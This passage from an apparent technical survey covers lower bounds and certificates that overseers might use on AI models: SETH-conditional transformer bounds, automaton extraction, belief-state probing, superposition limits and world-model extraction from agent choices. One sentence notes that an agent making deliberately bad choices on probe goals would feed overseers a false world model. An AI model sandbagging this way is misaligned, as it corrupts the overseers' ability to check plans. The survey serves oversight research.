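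Neither Alman and Yu's bound nor Alman and Song's depended on the 3SUM or APSP hypotheses, but the refutations are still relevant because people believed those hypotheses for much the same reasons as the orthogonal vectors conjecture. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a note from two years earlier about why people believed the 3SUM hypothesis. The reasons given were many researchers' failure to find a faster algorithm and the writer's own opinion. The writer contrasts this with P ≠ NP, where a fast algorithm for SAT would imply fast algorithms for every problem in NP.

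### Whether orthogonal vectors has fallen

Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that a bound implied by SETH could still hold if SETH is false. The new k-SAT algorithms also aren't known to speed up orthogonal vectors, because the reduction only shows that a fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors would give a fast one for k-SAT.

No known algorithm solves orthogonal vectors, on n vectors of length c log n, in time n^(2−ε) with a single ε > 0 that works for every c. The best known algorithm, from 2015, takes time n^(2−1/O(log c)). This is truly subquadratic for any fixed c, but the saving shrinks towards zero as c grows, which is why the conjecture lets c depend on ε. Alman and Vassilevska Williams name orthogonal vectors as a problem that their methods do not speed up. Their algorithm saves time by computing a small, specified set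 of entries in a matrix product, whereas any pair of vectors might be the orthogonal one. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, also lists the conjecture as open.

Some evidence for the conjecture doesn't depend on SETH. Chukhin proved a version of it for fixed-depth circuits of AND and OR gates, with vectors whose length is a large enough power of log n. But small circuits of this kind cannot compute a majority vote, which attention can do by averaging, so the result doesn't cover transformers.

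Several other hypotheses could partly replace SETH. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) point out in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that a hypothesis about formulas with clauses of unlimited width is still open. By the splitting argument, it implies that no algorithm solves orthogonal vectors for every vector length d in time n^(2−ε) times a fixed power of d. Zhou uses a new assumption about a special family of formulas to support the orthogonal vectors conjecture for vectors whose length is a power of log n, but not for length c log n. Alman and Yu's reduction leaves the vectors unchanged, so under Zhou's assumption their bound would hold for documents with correspondingly longer keyword lists.

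Brunner and colleagues prefer the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which rules out only algorithms that take time 2^(L^(1−ε)) on formulas of length L. Many ETH-based bounds still hold under this hypothesis, with slightly smaller exponents. It does not support the orthogonal vectors conjecture, because a truly subquadratic algorithm for orthogonal vectors would only reduce the exponent for k-SAT from N to (1 − ε/2)N, which the hypothesis allows.

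Fischer (2026), in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, removed another source of support by using AI to refute a hypothesis that had implied the hardness of orthogonal vectors for longer vectors. Alman and Yu's bound has not been refuted, but there is less reason to believe it now than in September 2026.

### Formal and practical speed

The new algorithms make almost no difference in practice. For a billion numbers, n² is less than 2% larger than n^1.9992, and the ratio reaches 2 only when n is 2^1250, or about 10^376. For SAT, the inputs must be even larger before the improvement matters. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's best algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. Dias and Lima looked at the running time that the proof guarantees. For formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable,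 it is better than 2^N only if the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits.

A certificate, however, depends on the formal result, because the hypothesis is a premise and a false premise cannot support the conclusion. An overseer could not repair the argument by noting that nobody has published a practical fast algorithm, since a trained network might use an unpublished one. The refutations are also no evidence that any current model compares documents faster than before.

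### Bounds that remain, and what to record

The table lists the main transformer bounds by what they assume. The refutations do not affect the first ten rows.

| Bound | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|
| Sanford and colleagues: copying with one layer | None |
| Hampe and colleagues: dictionary lookup with one layer | None |
| Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues: next-token frequencies with one layer | None |
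| Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye: number of heads for odd or even | None |
| Peng and colleagues: composing functions with one layer | None |
| Chen and colleagues: chains of functions in decoders | None |
| Wang: pointer chains with limited attention memory | None |
| Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang: layers for alternating blocks | None |
| Sanford and colleagues: layers for k hops | One-versus-two-cycle conjecture |
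| Merrill and Sabharwal: permutations at fixed depth | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Alman and Yu: comparing documents | Orthogonal vectors conjecture |
| Alman and Song: approximating attention | SETH, or the orthogonal vectors conjecture |

The last row has two entries because Alman and Yu's single head gives another proof that attention is hard to compute. Approximating that head's output to within about 1/(3n) would solve orthogonal vectors, so the orthogonal vectors conjecture is enough to prove hardness. *Poly-attention* bases its lower bounds on the hardness of Max-2SAT, the problem of satisfying as many two-variable clauses as possible, so an overseer would have to check that assumption separately.

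Alman and Yu also cite a bound on faster attention that does not depend on any of the refuted hypotheses. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky proved that certain approximations, which replace the table of attention weights with a sparse or low-rank one, cannot do k-hop induction as efficiently as ordinary transformers. This bound covers fewer designs than Alman and Yu's theorem, but an overseer can still rely on it.

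An overseer should record the weakest assumption that each conditional certificate's proof needs, including its parameters. Someone who had written only "assumes SETH" beside Alman and Yu's bound would have discarded the bound in October, although the proof also works from the orthogonal vectors conjecture. The record should also include the date on which someone last checked the assumption, the best known algorithm for the underlying problem, and any other hypotheses that support the assumption. With these details, overseers would have known in advance which certificates to review when SETH failed. The record should also include an instruction to mark the conclusion as unsupported, rather than false, if the assumption fails, until someone finds another proof or a model that violates the bound.

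## Memory and width: what a network's state must hold

A task can require memory as well as time. In 1957, John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved a theorem about memory that gives a stronger conclusion about the inside of a machine than any other known lower bound. It determines the whole algorithm of the smallest machines that can perform a given task.

The theorem concerns finite automata, which read a string one symbol at a time and are always in one of a fixed number of states. An automaton's next state depends only on its current state and the symbol it reads. Some states are accepting, and the automaton accepts a string if it finishes in one of them. The set of strings it accepts is its language, and the languages of finite automata are called regular.

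Let u and v be two strings that an automaton might have read so far. A continuation w separates them if exactly one of the strings uw and vw belongs to the language. If the automaton is in the same state after u and v, it is also in the same state after uw and vw, so it gives the same answer to both and is wrong about one. A correct automaton must therefore be in different states after u and v whenever some continuation separates them. The same argument applies to the equality problem, with Alice's message in place of the state.

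### Dividing by three

Suppose an automaton reads a binary number from left to right and must accept it if it is divisible by three. Reading a bit b turns the value x into 2x + b, so the new remainder depends only on the old remainder and b.

| Remainder so far | After reading 0 | After reading 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |

When the automaton reads 1101 (thirteen), the remainder goes from 0 to 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the automaton rejects. It must accept at remainder 0 and reject at remainders 1 and 2, so remainder 0 needs its own state. Remainders 1 and 2 also need different states, because reading another 1 produces a multiple of three only from remainder 1. A correct automaton therefore needs at least three states. Three are enough, because two histories with the same remainder lead to the same answer whatever bits follow.

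A correct automaton with exactly three states must use one for each remainder, and the table then fixes every move, so two such automata can differ only in the names of their states. *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the smallest automaton for any regular language is likewise unique up to renaming. It has one state for each class of histories, where two histories belong to the same class if every continuation gives the same answer for both. By this rule, tracking five cups takes 120 states.

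Part of this result assumes only that the device is right on every string of up to 20 bits. Such a device must distinguish the three remainders after every history of up to 19 bits. This gives a lower bound on its memory that has no unknown constant and needs no conjecture, but the bound is less than two bits.

A tester who knows that an automaton has at most m states can check it completely by testing every string of up to m + 1 bits, because if the automaton ever errs on this task, it errs on one of those strings. For a three-state automaton, that means testing all strings of up to four bits. A recurrent network, which carries a list of numbers from each token to the next, is also an automaton if its precision is finite. But a network with 160,000 bits of state could have 2^160,000 states, which makes the complete test infeasible.

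### When the network is larger than the minimum

Larger automata have more freedom in what they store. One could track the remainder on division by six and accept when it is 0 or 3. Another could store the whole number, up to some maximum length, and divide by three at the end. In both cases the state determines the remainder on division by three, even before the second automaton computes it.

Merging equivalent states turns any correct automaton into the smallest one, so the smallest automaton summarizes every correct one. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) describes a fast algorithm for this merging. If a network has more states than it needs, the theorem guarantees that some function maps its states to the three remainders, but not that the function is simple or that the network ever computes it.

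A transformer has even more freedom because it keeps vectors for every earlier position. The first-layer vectors encode the tokens themselves, so different histories automatically produce different states. At any one position, the transformer needs only enough information to give the answer there.

Even so, trained transformers often do keep an automaton's states apart. In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025), transformers learned two regular languages perfectly, and a linear classifier could separate the automaton's states using the transformers' internal values. On a third language, the transformers reached at most 98.3% accuracy, and even a nonlinear classifier could not fully separate the states. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves a counterpart of the uniqueness theorem for one class of transformers.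 The smallest machine that matches such a transformer's behaviour is unique, and it can never return to a state it has left. Division by three requires returning to earlier states, so these transformers cannot do it for inputs of every length.

### Extracting an automaton

The theorem also suggests a way to find out which automaton a network imitates. The L* algorithm fills in a table with histories as rows, continuations as columns and the network's outputs in the cells. If two rows differ, their histories belong to different states. This step requires only the network's outputs. L* then constructs a candidate automaton, and someone must check whether it matches the network on every string, which is generally intractable.

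Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, approximate this check using the network's internal states. They divide the possible states into regions, treat each region as one state, and compare the resulting automaton with the proposed one. When the two automata disagree on a string, they run the network on it. If the network contradicts the proposal, the proposal is wrong; otherwise, they split a region. Several regions can correspond to one state of the proposal, as expected when a network is larger than the minimum. Agreement between the two automata doesn't prove that the network is equivalent to the proposal. However, the method did find strings that some networks misclassified despite 100% accuracy on their training and test data, which showed that these networks had not learned the intended language.

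Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, adapted the method to one-layer transformers. They recovered the exact target automaton in 17 of 18 runs on six simple languages. The method failed on the language of strings with an odd number of 1s, where the transformers were correct only for strings of up to about 17 symbols on average. However, Adriaensen and Maene had trained these transformers to output the automaton's state, so it isn't surprising that the method found those states. They also showed that a transformer that has learned the wrong language can score perfectly on a common accuracy measure that counts correctly accepted strings.

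### Beliefs about a hidden state

Language models predict probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting strings. The corresponding theory uses hidden Markov models, in which a process moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each move. A perfect predictor must work out the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. These probabilities are its belief state. If η is the current belief state, written as a row vector, and T^(x) is the matrix of probabilities for moves that emit token x, the belief state after seeing x is ηT^(x) divided by the sum of its entries.

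*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a process that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit. If an observer starts at an unknown point in the cycle and sees 01, the random bit must come next. If the observer sees 10, the next bit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The next bit is therefore 0 or 1 with equal probability in both cases, but the bit after that is always 0 in the first case and is 1 with probability 3/4 in the second. A perfect predictor that relies only on a stored state must therefore have a different state for each history. A transformer could instead attend to the earlier tokens again when it needs them.

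Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on such processes and used linear regression to look for the belief states. For a process with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal pattern inside a triangle. They found this pattern in a two-dimensional slice of the network's 64-dimensional internal values. It appeared gradually during training and vanished when they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs.

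A second process has many belief states that give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's internal representations matched distances between beliefs well (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but matched distances between next-token predictions poorly (R² = 0.31). Not all of the beliefs could be read from the last layer, so Shai and colleagues combined the layers to recover them.

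Later papers examine how transformers store beliefs. According to *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), attention cannot carry out the ideal belief update exactly, which distorts the geometric pattern of the stored beliefs. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) finds that a transformer trained on several hidden processes at once represents each process along its own set of directions, perpendicular to those for the other processes.

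*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extends this to processes that react to each other's outputs. If ten parts have three hidden states each and the beliefs about them stay independent, one joint belief takes 3^10 − 1 = 59,048 numbers, while ten separate beliefs hold the same information in 20. When Ehrlich and colleagues replaced the belief about one of two interacting processes, the network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to those the new belief implies. The replacement did not work for every process they tried.

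Evidence from large models is more recent. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models 20,000-token sequences from 40 hidden Markov models, most of which they had designed for the experiment. Linear regression recovered the beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. These figures overstate the result, because R² was also surprisingly high for most kinds of process when the input had no long-range structure. But R² was usually higher on the real sequences, by roughly the amount the theory predicts.

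Ordinary text is harder to study because nobody knows its hidden states. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) planted a known variable by steering a language model between eight unrelated directions as it wrote. A small transformer trained on the text tracked the variable with an R² of 0.49. A control model whose training text switched between the eight directions in no particular order still reached 0.41, so most of the score came from recognizing each direction in the text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for belief patterns that nobody had planted and found 13 candidates, only a few of which passed further tests.

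### Answering a question that comes later

Division by three requires less than two bits of memory, but other tasks require much more. Kozachinskiy and colleagues turn the INDEX problem into a task for a single network. In right-hand indexing, the network reads n bits and then a number i, and must output the i-th bit. In left-hand indexing, it reads i before the bits.

A recurrent network that does right-hand indexing must have the whole n-bit string in its state before i arrives. Anyone could recover the string by saving that state and running the network on from it once for each value of i, so the state, across all layers, needs at least n bits. By the formula for INDEX given earlier, which has no unknown constant, a recurrent network that is right 99% of the time on random strings of 10,000 bits must still store at least roughly 9,200 bits of information about the string.

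To cover networks with infinite precision, Kozachinskiy and colleagues also count the operations needed to extract a stored bit. They consider causal layers, whose output at each position depends only on that position and earlier ones. Suppose a layer's earlier inputs can be packed into p real numbers, and its output can be computed from those numbers and the current input in t steps of arithmetic, comparison or exponentiation. The layer's causal complexity is the larger of its width and the smallest possible value of p + t.

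A result from learning theory limits how many yes-or-no answers such a procedure can control independently. The limit is proportional to p²t² for a procedure with p adjustable numbers and t operations. Right-hand indexing requires n independent answers, one for each value of i, so p × t must grow at least in proportion to √n. This requirement holds for any fixed number of layers whose causal complexity grows more slowly than every power of n.

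The table shows how many small layers each architecture needs. Here, a small layer's parameter count must also grow more slowly than every power of n. Linear attention replaces the stored lists with running sums. State-space models, such as Mamba, update their state by a rule that is linear in the previous state.

| Architecture | Index first | Index last |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention, with or without access to later positions | 2 | 1 |
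| Linear attention with access to later positions | 2 | 2 |
| Linear attention without it | 2 | No fixed number is enough |
| State-space model | 2 | No fixed number is enough |
| Recurrent network | 1 | No fixed number is enough |

Ordinary attention does well when the index i comes last because it keeps every position's list and can look up the right one. When the index comes first, a recurrent network only has to store i and, once it reaches position i, the bit there. A single attention layer fails in that order because the string's contribution to the last position's average doesn't depend on i. A second layer solves the problem because each position can first retrieve i.

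Kozachinskiy and colleagues also trained networks of width 16 on strings of 8 to 64 bits, with five runs per configuration. Perfect test accuracy was reached in 158 of 160 runs where the theory provides a small solution. Where the theory rules out a small solution for long inputs, the number of successful runs fell as the strings got longer, from 70 of 75 at 8 bits to 51 at 16, 13 at 32 and none at 64.

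The memory bound doesn't explain the failures at 64 bits. A recurrent layer of width 16 with 32-bit numbers has 512 bits of state, eight times the length of the string. One-layer recurrent networks averaged 66% accuracy on right-hand indexing at this length, which certifies only about five bits of memory of the string. Kozachinskiy and colleagues say that a failure in training isn't evidence of impossibility. Even networks that were perfect on 64-bit strings were right only about 51% of the time on 32-bit strings.

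*On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) connects memory with depth for state-space models with finite precision. A model with L layers, a state of d numbers in each layer and p bits per number can compose L + 3 functions on N elements only if d²p is at least N/L³ times an unspecified constant. The d² arises because a block of text acts on a layer's state through a table of about d² numbers. A model with L + 4 layers can do the same task with one number of about log N bits per layer. Writing a chain of thought while the input is still arriving can remove the bound, but writing one after the whole input doesn't.

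### How many features can share a layer's neurons

Counting arguments also apply to a network's weights. Researchers often describe a network's internals by its features, the properties of the input that it detects, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge. Each number in a layer's list is one neuron's output. A layer can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of neuron outputs, nearly perpendicular to the others. This is called superposition, and it works as long as few features are active at once. The number of features that n neurons can represent this way grows exponentially with n.

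In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) prove that a layer can compute far fewer new features than it can represent. Their main task has m input features, of which at most two are active at once, and m′ output features, each the AND of two particular inputs. The same architecture must handle every version of the task, with only the weights changing. No two versions can share weights, so if there are V versions, nearly all of them need weights that take about log2 V bits or more to describe. Fewer than one version in a thousand can have a description more than ten bits shorter than log2 V.

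For example, a million inputs form about 5 × 10^11 pairs, and choosing one pair takes 38.9 bits. With a million outputs, the weights must therefore hold about 38.9 million bits to specify a pair for each output. At 16 bits per weight, that is 2.4 million weights, or one square matrix of width 1,560. The layer would then compute about 640 features for every neuron. (If the order of the outputs doesn't matter, the weights need only about 20 million bits, or a width of 1,130.) By the same count, a square matrix of width 10,000 can compute at most about 33 million such features.

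In general, the weights need a number of bits proportional to m′ log m′. With square matrices, a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight, the number of neurons must grow at least in proportion to √(m′ log m′). Adler and Shavit construct networks that need only about √(log m′) times this minimum. The toy networks in *Compressed Computation* (2025) are far from the limit because they have few neurons but many weights.

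A layer that computes more features than it has neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron, so an auditor who examined neurons one at a time would misread what they do. The lower bound limits how many computed features can share the layer's neurons, and therefore how many an auditor might have to look for.

Turning the bound into a certificate for a particular network is harder. The bound covers nearly all versions of the task, but not every one, and a regular version, such as the AND of every two neighbouring inputs, has a very short description. The test inputs also matter. In the example above, a random pair of active inputs triggers an output only twice in a million trials, so a network that never responded would score 99.9998%. Adler and Shavit's bound for networks that make errors requires test inputs on which different versions of the task give clearly different outputs. A layer's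 features are also inside the network, so an outsider usually can't observe whether the layer computes them correctly.

### Present, readable and used

If a recurrent network reads 10,000 bits and is then asked about one of them, its state must hold all 10,000 because the question could be about any of them. When the question is about bit 17, the other 9,999 make no difference to the answer. A memory bound of this kind guarantees that each distinction the state must keep would matter for some continuation, but not necessarily for the one that follows.

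The bound also doesn't determine how the state stores information. Suppose someone adds a step to a recurrent network that scrambles its state with a fixed one-to-one code, and another that unscrambles it before the next token. The outputs and the information in the state stay the same, but linear regression might no longer recover any of that information. Shai and colleagues' discovery that beliefs are linearly readable is therefore a fact about training that counting states could not have established. A limit on the number of operations, like the one in causal complexity, does restrict the form of storage somewhat, because the network must be able to recover each bit in few operations.

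Later layers may not use a belief that can be read from earlier ones. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, tested this in Qwen-3-1.7B by copying internal values from a run on one sequence into a run on another. When beliefs about the hidden state were important for prediction, linear regression could recover them in the first three layers. Yet replacing all the values at the final position in those layers didn't move the prediction towards the one that the copied belief implied. Later layers can presumably gather the evidence again from other positions. Similarly, when Balcells and colleagues altered beliefs in early layers, the original prediction reappeared in later ones.

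The reverse pattern also occurs. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) reports that, in a model fine-tuned to make recommendations by Bayes' rule, changing the belief had its largest effect in roughly layers 15 to 22. The belief was still readable in the top layers, but changing it there had no effect.

The belief readable from a model's internal values can also support better predictions than the model makes. Balcells and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted about as well as an ideal predictor that sees only the last three to five tokens, although its internal values contained enough information to do better. Dai and colleagues likewise conclude that the models they studied rely on approximations based on a short window of recent tokens. In their starkest case, OLMo-2-1B, the internal values contained a clearly readable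 belief, but even replacing all the values at the final position with those from another run did not produce the prediction that the other run's belief implied.

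## Agents that reach many goals: the world model in their choices

The bounds so far concern the memory, width, depth or time that a task requires. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) reaches a conclusion about a system's internals without using any of these. It proves that if an agent can reach a wide enough range of goals, its choices reveal how its environment works. An agent here is any system that chooses actions to pursue a goal it is given. A world model is a set of predictions about what each action will lead to in each situation.

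This result is about information rather than computing resources. It requires certain behaviour from the agent but sets no limit on its resources, so it applies to agents of any size, speed or architecture. It belongs with the lower bounds because it also draws a conclusion about a system's internals from competence alone.

### The good regulator theorem

The idea goes back at least to 1970, when Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator keeps something within limits, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature.

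The theorem proves less than the paper's title claims. It covers only the simplest of the regulators that make the outcome as predictable as possible, and it shows that these respond to each state of the system with one fixed action. Conant and Ashby counted this rule for choosing actions as a model, but Richens and colleagues object that the rule could assign the same action to every state. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, add that the theorem does not cover more complicated regulators, which John Baez and John Wentworth had already noted in blog posts. The original version also assumes that the regulator knows the system's state perfectly, according to *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026).

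Virgo and colleagues proved a replacement theorem that covers every good regulator. If an agent keeps itself and its environment within acceptable limits, an observer can assign a belief to each of its internal states. The belief is the set of environment states that can occur with that internal state while regulation is working. These beliefs change consistently as the agent acts and senses. Virgo and colleagues stress that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the system. The model may also be trivial. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its "belief" is always that the door is somewhere acceptable. Because the theorem applies even to a doorstop, it does not give an overseer a useful certificate.

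Richens and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring success at many different goals, which no constant rule can achieve.

### Environments, goals and failure rates

In the theorem, the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. If the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent always sees the current state, and it can reach any state from any other by some sequence of actions. A world model is an estimate of P for every combination of s, a and s′.

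A simple goal is to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next step, or eventually. A composite goal consists of one or more lists of simple goals, and the agent succeeds if it completes any one list in order. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth n of a composite goal is the length of its longest list.

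The failure rate δ compares the agent with the best possible one. For every composite goal of depth up to n, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest achievable probability. If the best possible agent would reach a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.5 must reach it at least 40% of the time.

The theorem states that anyone who can observe the choices of such an agent can compute an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, with

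|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and n = 51, the error is at most 0.1 if δ = 0 and about 0.14 if δ = 0.5. Even an agent with δ = 0.9 reveals P to within 0.1 if it can handle goals of depth 501. The theorem assumes a deterministic agent, one that always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.

### Reading a probability from choices

Suppose a robot can push a jammed door, which opens with probability P, and can always return to the closed door to try again. To find P, an overseer gives the robot an either-or goal:

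- start with action A, then push the door N times and have it open at most k times; or
- start with action B, then push the door N times and have it open more than k times.

The robot's first action commits it to one of the two outcomes. After that, it cannot influence how often the door opens, so its best strategy is to choose the likelier outcome. The overseer raises k from zero until the robot switches from B to A, then divides k at the switch by N to get the estimate. The depth of this goal is 2N + 1, because each try adds two steps to the list, so n = 51 corresponds to 25 tries.

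The table shows the choices for ten tries when P is 0.7.

| k | Opens at most k times | Opens more than k times | Choice with δ = 0 | Choice with δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | B | B |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | B | A or B |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | A | A or B |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | A | A |

A perfect agent switches at k = 7, which gives the correct estimate of 0.7. An agent with δ = 0.5 may commit to the less likely outcome if that outcome is at least half as likely as the other. It could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate is between 0.6 and 0.8.

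The overseer needs only the agent's first action for each query, so the robot never has to push the door. For 25 tries, a binary search over k finds a switch in about five queries.

### Agents that break the assumptions

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this algorithm in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount of training. At every amount of training and every goal depth, the agents failed completely on some goals, so their worst-case δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing.

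The algorithm still worked. With 500 training steps and goals of depth 10, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171. With 10,000 steps, it was 0.066 at depth 10, 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 at depth 600. Beyond a depth of about 100, deeper goals hardly reduced the error, presumably because the agents had learned the probabilities imperfectly.

These agents planned with an explicit world model, although the algorithm used only their choices. The experiment therefore shows that the extraction method works even when an agent's competence is uneven, but it provides no evidence that agents built without a world model acquire one.

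Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proved that a low average failure rate is enough. His limit on the average error has one main term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N and another that is slightly larger than the average failure rate and does not shrink as goals get longer. An agent that fails 5% of the time on average can therefore never be guaranteed to reveal the probabilities to better than about 0.05. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) covers agents that meet the failure-rate limit on most goals and can use only some actions in each state. Their choices reveal a partial model of only those actions.

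### Agents that need no model

The error bound is useless at n = 1, and Richens and colleagues proved that no method can do better for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Suppose two switches have the same chance of turning on a lamp. An agent that must turn it on at the next step can always use the left switch, and this is optimal whether the chance is 1% or 99%. In general, an optimal choice for the next step shows that no other action was more likely to succeed, but it doesn't limit how likely success was.

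Critics found the same weakness in the good regulator theorem. An overseer who sees an agent perform perfectly at one-step tasks therefore can't conclude from this theorem that the agent has a world model.

### Randomized agents and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. Exactly one of the outcomes A and B occurs, so an agent that chose between them by tossing a fair coin would succeed half the time. Its failure rate on these goals would be at most 0.5, but its choices would reveal nothing. For P = 0.5 and 25 tries, Cifuentes's formula limits the error to about 0.18 when δ = 0 and 0.28 when δ = 0.4, compared with 0.10 and 0.13 for deterministic agents.

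Cifuentes also simplified the goals. The original goals list every acceptable sequence of successes and failures, which for 25 tries means 2^25, or about 34 million, sequences. Each of his goals lists just two, such as "the door opens three times in a row, or it fails to open once". If P is 0.7, a perfect agent prefers three openings (34%) to one failure (30%), but prefers one failure to four openings (24%). These two choices show that P is between about 0.68 and 0.72.

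The most surprising extension covers environments that the agent sees only partly or not at all. Given unlimited time, a blind robot that moves at random will reach the door and push it as often as necessary. Its only real decision is the first one, between A and B. Cifuentes points out that this decision requires only arithmetic with P, and that the robot could reach its goal without ever knowing it. The result might also fail if the agent had to reach its goals quickly.

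This extension shows how much the theorem depends on its choice of goals. An either-or goal is almost a direct question about a probability, so an agent that answers enough of these questions correctly must contain information about those probabilities. If the goals were instead about what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, even a perfect agent would need no information about the environment.

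Nayebi's approach to partial observation does use the agent's observations. The agent bets on whether a given series of actions will produce certain observations, and it may remember what it has seen. If its memory is the same after two histories, it makes the same bet after both, much as an automaton gives the same answer whenever it is in the same state. Suppose that in 20% of cases, the memory is the same after two histories that call for opposite bets, and the right bet for each has at least an 80% chance of winning. Then the average failure rate must be at least 7.5%. A lower measured rate would prove that the agent's memory distinguishes between more of these histories.

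An agent makes the same simple bet whether an outcome's probability is 60% or 90%, so the bet reveals only which outcome is more likely. To recover the probability, Nayebi has the agent choose between a bet on the event and a lottery with a known chance of winning, and varies that chance. If the agent always chooses correctly, the typical error with ten different lotteries is at most 0.05.

### Whether the agent computes with the model

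An agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action, given a goal and what has happened so far. The theorem proves that the policy determines a world model, but not the stronger claim that the agent uses a world model to compute its choices.

Richens and colleagues read the theorem strongly, arguing that a world model "must be encoded in the activations" of any sufficiently capable agent, because a network's policy is a function of its activations, the internal values it produces as it runs. They also compare their algorithm with training a probe on the activations, where the probe might have learned the world model itself. Their algorithm needs no training, is the same for every agent, and uses only the agent's choices, which contain less information than its activations. They further argue that a general agent must learn how its environment works during training, so "model-free" training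 does not avoid the difficulty of learning a model.

The last point follows from the theorem if learning a model means acquiring the information in it. The conclusion about activations needs a qualification. For each either-or goal, the agent only has to choose between A and B, and the algorithm assembles the model from thousands of these choices, made in separate runs. The theorem therefore doesn't require the whole model to be present in the activations during any one run, or any part of the network to store P as a number.

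A lookup table can satisfy the theorem too. The environment in the experiment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. With 25 tries, a table of 50,000 one-bit entries could store the right first action for every either-or goal, and a smaller table could store the routes back to each state. This agent's choices would reveal the same world model as a planning agent's, but it would never predict anything. The counting argument that excludes Levesque's addition table can't exclude one this small. It does exclude a table covering all composite goals of depth 51, because their number grows doubly exponentially with depth, but it relies on a limit on the agent's size that the theorem doesn't assume.

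*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) makes a similar objection to the good regulator theorem, which requires a model to be present but not to be causally active. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their own result proves a model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it for planning, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. Their theorem thus supports the weaker reading, and an overseer who wants to show that an agent plans with its model has to look inside the agent.

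### What an overseer can learn

The theorem's behavioural premise is hard to check, because δ compares the agent with the best possible agent. To calculate how well the best agent would do on the either-or goals, a tester must already know P. Such a tester can confirm that the agent has this information too, but learns nothing new about the environment.

The algorithm is more useful for finding out what an agent expects. Richens and colleagues show that it recovers an agent's world model, even an incorrect one, with the same error bound, as long as the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to that model. An overseer can then compare the agent's expectations with what happens and find goals the agent is likely to fail before it attempts them. Suppose the door opens half the time, but the robot switches only at k = 20 out of 25, as if it expected the door to open 80% of the time. At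 k = 19 it committed to more than 19 openings, which has a probability of about 0.2%, so its failure rate on that goal is at least 99.8%.

Richens and colleagues also suggest extracting a world model from an agent that knows more than its overseers. Several proposals for AI safety need an accurate model of the environment to check whether a plan is safe, and people may be unable to build one. The extracted model would become more accurate as the agent became more capable. But the overseers would have to trust the agent to choose competently on the either-or goals, since deliberately bad choices would produce a false model.

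The algorithm is particularly weak at detecting rare events. With 25 tries, a perfect agent commits to "no occurrences" for any event with a probability below about 2.7%, so the algorithm estimates the probability as zero. To detect an accident that happens once in a thousand times, the overseer would need goals with 693 tries, or a depth of 1,387. An agent competent only at shorter goals need not know about such accidents at all. The theorem also assumes that the agent can always return and try again, which it can't do after an irreversible accident.

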